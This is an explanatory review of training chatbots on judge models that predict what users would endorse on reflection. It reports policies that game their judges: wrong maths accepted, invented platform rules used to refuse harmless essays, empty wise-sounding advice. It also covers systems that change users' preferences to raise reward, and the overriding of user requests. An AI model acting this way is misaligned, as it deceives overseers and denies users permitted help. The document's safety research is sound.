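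People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four language models for it. In one story, students vote on whether to write a term paper alone or in groups of three. The researchers told each model that it was a particular student who had chosen one option, then asked what percentage of people would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would choose to work alone when told it had chosen that option, and 40% when told it had chosen the group. The corresponding human estimates in the original psychological study were 67.4% and 45.9%. Each of the four models showed the effect in three of the four stories.

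A judge with this tendency would predict that the user will come to agree with it. But the researchers assigned the choices, so the estimates may show only that a model is influenced by what the prompt tells it about itself. The researchers did this because the models hardly varied when free to choose. GPT-4, for instance, played 40 students and chose to work alone every time. The students differed only in name, gender and nationality, so there may have been no good reason for the answer to change, but the result raises the concern that a model can give the same opinion for everyone it plays.

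Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the gap between the two estimates. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4's gap from 20 points to 0.3 on a story about funding space research, but having it reason and then reconsider increased the gap from 8.3 points to 24.5 on a story about a supermarket.

All four models are now old, and other evidence from the same year shows that models can set aside their own choices when explicitly told to. *Right vs. Right* (2024) had models choose between two actions in ethical dilemmas, then told them to favour the value behind the other action. The five most responsive models switched in 71% (GPT-4o) to 85% (Mistral-7B-Instruct) of the dilemmas. This is similar to the test of changing a fact about the user, but easier, because the prompt named the value to favour, whereas a real user's message might mention only that she has two children and a mortgage.

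A judge can also respond to a fact about someone and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers told each model that it was a heroin user choosing between money now and more money later. The 4-billion-parameter model became even more impatient, while the 8-billion-parameter model wrote that it was trying to build better habits and that waiting might help its recovery. Real heroin users tend to choose more impulsively than other people, so the larger model's story predicted their choices poorly.

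The larger model might have been right about endorsement, though, since many people with an addiction would, on reflection, want to have waited. But its task was to predict a choice, and it gave something closer to what the person might wish she had chosen. A hopeful idea of reflection replaced the immediate preference, which is the reverse of the usual worry. That substitution would also reduce criterion sensitivity, because a judge that gives the reflective answer when asked about approval will give the same answer when asked about endorsement. Without asking the people concerned, a developer can't tell whether the model has insight into what they would endorse or is repeating a familiar story about recovery.

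### Going back to the user

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, show how researchers could do that. They built a browser extension that detects when someone asks a chatbot about a practical matter, such as travel, shopping or a job application, and prompts them to rate the conversation. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Users decide each time whether to share their browsing history from the period in between.

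Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which led to a second rating. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these changes to checking the answer against other sources or going back over their options, not to the passage of time.

This is the right kind of data for the last test, but there is very little of it. The p-value for trust is 0.045, which is weak evidence because participants rated six qualities and all 71 second ratings came from the same eight people. The related event also doesn't prove that anyone followed the chatbot's advice. In a larger version, a judge could read each conversation and predict which ratings would fall, without seeing the second ratings. Participants would also need to compare two responses, because a drop in the rating of one response doesn't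 show which alternative they would have endorsed.

A judge may match people's later answers without having learned anything about reflection. If people who have had time to think mostly favour the longer response, for example, a judge that only counts words will match most of their answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a simple model using only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. Developers should therefore check how well length and tone alone predict the later answers.

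### How strong the evidence is for each kind of endorsement

Informed endorsement has the best support, but only when the judge receives the relevant facts. In the hindsight experiments, revealing whether a product met the customer's needs raised true utility even though the question stayed the same. There is much less reason to trust a prompt that only adds the words "if she knew all the relevant facts". According to the clinical review, judges told to check medical notes for completeness detected missing facts at close to chance. Making them check each fact in the transcript against the note helped, but only partly. A judge that misses omissions when it has the transcript is unlikely to think of the friend's unpaid suppliers when nobody has mentioned them.

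The evidence for retrospective endorsement is weak. The shoppers in the hindsight experiments and the eight people with the browser extension revised their ratings, so there is something to predict, but no one has tested whether a judge can predict it from the conversation alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a definition that could guide such a test, but not a measurement. It scores a course of events by how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back with the preferences she has by then, and counts her as dissatisfied if she would have preferred some change that was readily available. This is stricter than asking whether she is happy with how things turned out. The user whose friend's business thrives may be delighted and still think the chatbot should have told her to look at the accounts.

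The evidence for deliberated endorsement is weaker still, since neither the reflective-dialogue study nor PRISM compared people's verdicts before and after reflection. The tests in this section are also harder to apply. Changing a fact about the user only works as a test if the developer knows how the verdict should change, which is often unclear when the user's values may change too. Even asking the user again is less conclusive, because her answer may depend on how she reflected. A developer would have to specify the kind of reflection in the prompt, have people go through it, and compare the judge's verdicts only with theirs.

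## What a model trained on predicted endorsement may learn

A judge model can pass every test of wording and substance and still be a bad reward, because those tests use responses that existed before anyone trained a policy against the judge. Training pushes the policy's responses towards whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it overrates.

Suppose a policy can answer the question about the $30,000 in 100 different ways. The judge correctly scores 98 of them between 3 and 7 out of 10, but gives the other two a 9 when both deserve a 2. On a random sample, this judge is right 98% of the time. But a policy trained to raise the judge's scores will end up writing almost nothing except those two responses, so the user will get the worst advice of the 100.

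### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training a policy hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower its score under a better reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The effect is easiest to see in mathematics, where researchers can look up the right answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems. A judge model saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right. The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's results on new problems changed after 150 steps of training against judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

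| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

All three judges accepted more answers, but the policy got no better at maths. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the training method wasn't the problem. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

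Better judges accepted fewer of this policy's wrong answers, but the share they accepted still rose during training. The largest judge went from accepting 22% at the start to 54% late in training, and the smallest went from 56% to 98%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason in writing are harder to exploit. The researchers studied general requests, which have no answer key, so they treated scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the truth and called it the "gold-standard judge". The model scored answers from 0 to 9 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used those judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. They then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new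 requests.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first. Some of these had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and the rest had learned only from its scores. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training went on |
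| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Fell as training went on |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores only | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Became very high |

A developer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the judge with the rubric, but the policies trained on it went wrong. By the end of training, every judge in the table gave the policies trained on it close to the highest possible score.

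The researchers then read what the successful policies had written. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, was asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change to become successful. It refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade such writing. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented rule banning essays about habits. gpt-oss-120b, acting as judge, gave the response a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the judge's prompt to warn against the strategy didn't help.

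The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, a better result than Gemini 2.5 got. Another policy, trained on paired comparisons, invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request.

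Checking one judge with another would therefore have made this training look like a success. The study didn't test endorsement, but a policy trained on predicted endorsement could presumably learn a similar trick, such as adding a note that the user has thought it over for a week and is grateful.

Other work suggests that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which reward models that reason before scoring did better in validation but often did worse once a policy trained against them. According to *EvoRS* (2026), developers need to test a judge on the responses that the policy writes during training, and especially on whether it can distinguish between several responses to the same request. For endorsement, that would require knowing what users would conclude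 about responses the policy has just written.

### Sounding wise

People who give good advice often speak carefully, ask a gentle question and mention the long term. A judge predicting what someone would endorse may well have learned that these habits go with good advice. They are also much easier for a policy to produce than the advice itself. After enough training, the user with the savings might get this:

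> It's wonderful that you want to support your friend. I'd gently invite you to ask what this investment means to you, and how it fits the life you want in ten years. There are risks as well as rewards, so be patient with yourself as you decide.

It doesn't mention the accounts, how hard it is to get the money out, or that the money is most of what she has. She could follow all of it and learn nothing new about the business.

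There is no direct evidence of this failure in a model trained on predicted endorsement, but researchers have seen similar failures elsewhere. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an LLM judge favoured certain keywords, and an automatic system for improving prompts rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock paragraph full of them. The scores rose, although the explanations were no better.

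One remedy is to have another model reduce each response to a list of its facts and suggestions, so that the judge scores only the list and doesn't see the tone. The list for the response above would be very short. This method requires an extra model call per response, and it hides real kindness, which a grieving user might endorse more than any suggestion.

A developer could instead collect the policy's highest-scoring responses during training, have people mark the empty ones, and retrain the judge on them. Liu and colleagues recommend something similar for judges in general, including training on adversarial responses, which they leave to future work. They also recommend updating the judge's prompt, although their own rewritten prompts did not stop the invented policies. Fixes that work on known examples may not generalise well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers tuned a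 judge on 15 software projects until it matched 80% of human labels, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 projects.

### Importing the judge's values

A user's message usually reveals little about her values, so the judge has to guess them. Training then teaches the policy to treat those guesses as what she really wants.

Suppose a man in his thirties asks for help turning down a promotion so that he can keep living with his parents. A judge that associates maturity with independence may predict that, on reflection, he would want to move out. The policy then learns to respond with a question about whether he is holding himself back. Since the same judge scores millions of responses, the policy steers everyone in his position the same way.

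The evidence comes from studies in which models simulate groups of people. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes two contrasting results from 2023. Argyle and colleagues found that when they gave a model someone's social background, its answers correlated with those of similar people. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of US demographic groups, even when the researchers steered the models towards a group. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that models partly match mainstream American opinion but distort the views of other regions and of some age and education groups. On some questions, a model gave the same answer whichever group it was simulating.

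These findings are all about opinions people already hold, which researchers can check against surveys. The judge's own values can more easily influence predictions of what people would think after reflection, because there is usually no survey to check those predictions against.

A judge can also be too ready to predict approval. Simulated users accept recommendations at unrealistically high rates, according to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026). If a judge had the same bias, it would predict that people endorse nearly everything, and its scores would contain little information. In the follow-up study of PRISM participants, Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when simulating the participants, favoured sycophantic answers about as strongly as the participants did. But the chatbots were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated with simulated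 users than with real ones. A developer who trains a policy on simulated conversations should therefore check it with real people.

Sharma and colleagues argue that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering people, even if it means well. In some of the Claude conversations they studied, the model called users' partners or relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they valued. On this view, a good response to the man would ask what he gets from living with his parents.

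A developer can reward that kind of question, or give the judge what users have said about their values. The developer can also show people the prediction and let them correct it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that some systems already involve users in checking outputs, but cautions in its subtitle that "participation may drive overtrust". For example, someone who has corrected a system twice may stop checking its predictions.

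### Changing the person until she agrees

Sounding wise and importing values both earn reward through prediction errors. But even a perfectly accurate prediction can be a bad reward if the response changes the person whose verdict is being predicted.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries turns out to be easier than keeping her to a diet. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

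In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates seeing one at −100 points. But seeing one changes his preferences, and he then rates each later one at +100. Showing him three in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing scores 0, so a system that maximises the total will change his preferences. The score would be even higher if the system counted only his final view, because by then he approves of all three.

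The same could happen with the savings. Suppose a response persuades the user that real friends don't worry about losing money. She invests, loses everything, and a year later says she would do it again. A judge that correctly predicts this gives the response a high score, so a more accurate judge makes the problem worse.

Carroll and colleagues show that having the judge predict what she would approve of with her current values can still reward influence that keeps a person's preferences as they are, an effect they call "reward lock-in". If Bob already loved conspiracy theories but would lose interest once he stopped seeing them, the system would keep showing him more. In another example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would otherwise have come to question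 them.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to define a good outcome when preferences change. Each one either rewarded objectionable influence or was so cautious that, in many situations, only doing nothing counted as optimal. The paper also notes that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. For example, few people would mind if an AI introduced someone to classical music and that person came to love it.

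These are theoretical results about toy examples, and they don't establish how trained chatbots behave. The Claude users who acted on conspiracy theories without regret show that people can come to endorse such a change, but no one had trained the model to cause it.

*Constructive Alignment* offers a formal way to limit the problem. Each moment t has a state of the world x, the person's preferences θ, her beliefs b, the AI's action a, and the design of the interaction m, such as how the system frames her options. Together they determine the next moment:

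$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The whole course of events up to time T is the trajectory τ. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but it may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

D_refl is the user's dissatisfaction with the trajectory, judged by her final preferences, θ_T, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate. If D_refl runs from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.2, a trajectory at 0.1 passes and one at 0.5 fails. Because ε_refl is only a limit, the system gains nothing by lowering D_refl from 0.1 to 0. But it can still lower D_refl from 0.5 to 0.1 by changing her preferences, and Alice's assistant would pass easily.

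Four further constraints are meant to prevent this:

- **Inner coherence.** A person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much over the trajectory.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** On average, the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
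- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity would protect Bob, because his new preferences rest on falsehoods. It wouldn't protect the user with the savings, who was persuaded about friendship and not about any fact. Inner coherence doesn't help her either, since a convert's wants and values may agree perfectly. She depends mainly on bounded influence, which has the formula

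$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here d is the distance between her average preferences under the policy π and under the baseline π₀. Suppose θ measures, from 0 to 1, how much loyalty matters to her compared with money. Under the baseline, θ stays at 0.3, while the policy raises it to 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.6 over three conversations. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so a total budget B of 0.5 rules the policy out.

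But the formula compares averages, so it can miss large changes. A policy that moved her to 0.6 half the time and to 0 the other half would average 0.3 and appear to have no influence. Someone also has to choose the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education it might be a human tutor, and concedes that a baseline of not intervening works badly for someone whose preferences already reflect an addiction.

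No one has tested the framework. The 2026 workshop paper calls it a sketch, reports no experiments, and leaves open how to measure dissatisfaction and where to set the limits. A system has to infer preferences and beliefs from what people write and do, so a developer using the framework would still need something like a judge model.

A cruder safeguard would be to have the judge predict two verdicts, one from the person as she is now and one from the person she would become, and reward only what both endorse. Alice's present self, who asked for help, would veto the fast food. But Charlie's present self might veto the therapy, and the safeguard doubles the number of judge calls.

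### Overriding what the user asked for

Suppose the user with the savings reads the warning, thinks about it, and writes, "I'm going ahead. Please write my friend a message saying I'm in for the full $30,000." A judge that predicts regret may score the message she asked for lower than a response that stalls or refuses. It might even give a higher score to a message that offers $5,000 and asks to see the accounts, which she may send without noticing the change. The endorsement prompt tells the judge to predict only what she would think later, so her explicit request doesn't affect the score unless the judge happens to consider it.

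No study has trained a policy on predicted endorsement and counted how often it does this. But the invented platform policy shows that a judge can reward refusing a harmless request when the refusal comes with an official-sounding reason. A judge might also reward a refusal justified by "You would thank me later."

A developer could add respect for the user's choices to the reward. In *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, Manir and Oates (2026) defined a score that rises with helpfulness and support for autonomy and falls with dependency and coercion. They generated several candidate responses and used the score to choose between them. The chosen responses scored 0.25 higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning and 0.07 higher than those from preference training, and were about as supportive. But choosing responses by a score will usually raise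 that score, so the result is weak evidence that users would feel less overruled.

People disagree about overriding more than any other failure, because some think a chatbot should resist its users more often than it does now. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes the dilemma in emotionally sensitive conversations. Overriding a user's request undermines her autonomy and trust, and may lead her to work around the system, but going along with everything abandons a duty of care.

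Anderson and colleagues argue for more resistance. They say that training on immediate approval is already a choice about whose interests count, and that it favours the user who wants to feel better in the next minute. People trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things. In one of the paper's examples, a user keeps asking a chatbot what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean, and it keeps answering that he's probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but weeks of them can stop her from facing the truth.

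They therefore want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose a role for the model: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The provider would state what the mode optimises for. When the model pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence. The user could then overrule it or switch modes. The ordinary chatbot would stay available for everyone else.

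Anderson and colleagues suggest three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which is close to predicting retrospective endorsement. The third compares whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people later report. They would use opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later, first to evaluate the mode and then, if the follow-ups prove valid, to train it. They report no results from such a mode.

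Critics can object to training on predicted endorsement even if every prediction is correct. People are entitled to make decisions they will regret, and foreseeing the regret doesn't give anyone else authority over the decision. The predicted self is also a strange authority, because the user can't question it. If she disagrees with the prediction, a developer can always say that she hasn't reflected enough, so nothing she says could count against it. A company with its own interests also decides which version of her the model should defer to. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and to whom a company is accountable if its system fails people or disadvantages some groups.

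Opting in resolves much of this for people who choose the coach, because they asked to be challenged. It doesn't justify using the same reward for the default chatbot, whose users never agreed to it. The override also gives only partial protection. It lets a user reject advice she disagrees with, but it doesn't help her if the model never mentions an option because training made that option less likely to come up. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and say that providers should audit these features.

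The two sides disagree less if the model adds information but still does what the user asks. It could write the message exactly as she wants it and add one line saying that she hasn't seen the accounts. Most critics of paternalism could accept that, and it gives her the fact most likely to matter later. The two sides still disagree when she has already told the chatbot to stop mentioning the risk. A coach she had chosen might reasonably raise it once more, but a default chatbot that did so would be hard to defend.

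### What each safeguard would catch

Developers can use some safeguards no matter which failure worries them most. None of these safeguards has been tested on a policy trained on predicted endorsement, so the table shows what can be inferred from their design.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against people's later reports | Weeks or months of waiting | Empty wisdom, imported values, overriding | Users whom the model has changed |
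| Mix in immediate ratings | Little, if ratings already exist | Overriding, advice that is no use | Changed users; flattery may return |
| Skip cases where predictions vary | Several judge calls per response | Some imported values | Errors that all the judges share |
| Keep the prediction advisory | Human review and slower improvement | Exploitation of the judge during training | The judge's ordinary mistakes |

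Later reports are the only one of these safeguards that would measure reflective endorsement directly, and they needn't cost much. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, two ten-minute follow-ups with each of 1,000 users would cost £4,000. The delay is a bigger problem. In Wang's experiments, policies were substantially exploiting every judge within about 50 steps on average, so reports that arrive a month later can only help with the next version of the model. The reports would also fail to show that Alice had changed, because she would say she was delighted. To detect the change, the developer would need to record what she wanted at the start.

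Mixing in immediate ratings works best when some response scores well on both predicted endorsement and immediate approval. Suppose the cautious response scores 0.62 for predicted endorsement and 0.35 for immediate approval, and the encouraging one scores 0.38 and 0.65. With equal weights, the encouraging response scores higher, 0.515 to 0.485, so training rewards flattery again. But a warm response that also tells her to see the accounts might score 0.60 and 0.55, for an average of 0.575. It beats both of the others whenever predicted endorsement has a weight between about 0.31 and 0.91. A developer should therefore make sure the policy can produce such responses before adjusting the weights.

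A developer can abstain by running several judges or several kinds of simulated reflection and ignoring any pair on which they disagree widely. For the woman with a job offer abroad and a frail father, the three procedures gave 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so a developer who skipped pairs with a spread above 0.3 would leave hers out. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, because they may share an assumption. If they all assume that adults should leave home, for example, they would agree about the man who lives with his parents. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation without removing it, and that errors can transfer between judges from different model families.

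A developer can use the predictions only as advice and leave them out of the reward. The judge could flag responses for a person to review, or the chatbot could show the user its prediction and let her decide what to do with it. Training then doesn't reward the policy for exploiting the judge's mistakes, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary responses remains a fair guide to how well it will do. This holds only as long as the developer doesn't repeatedly select the version of the policy that the judge scores highest, since that is a slower way of optimising against the judge.
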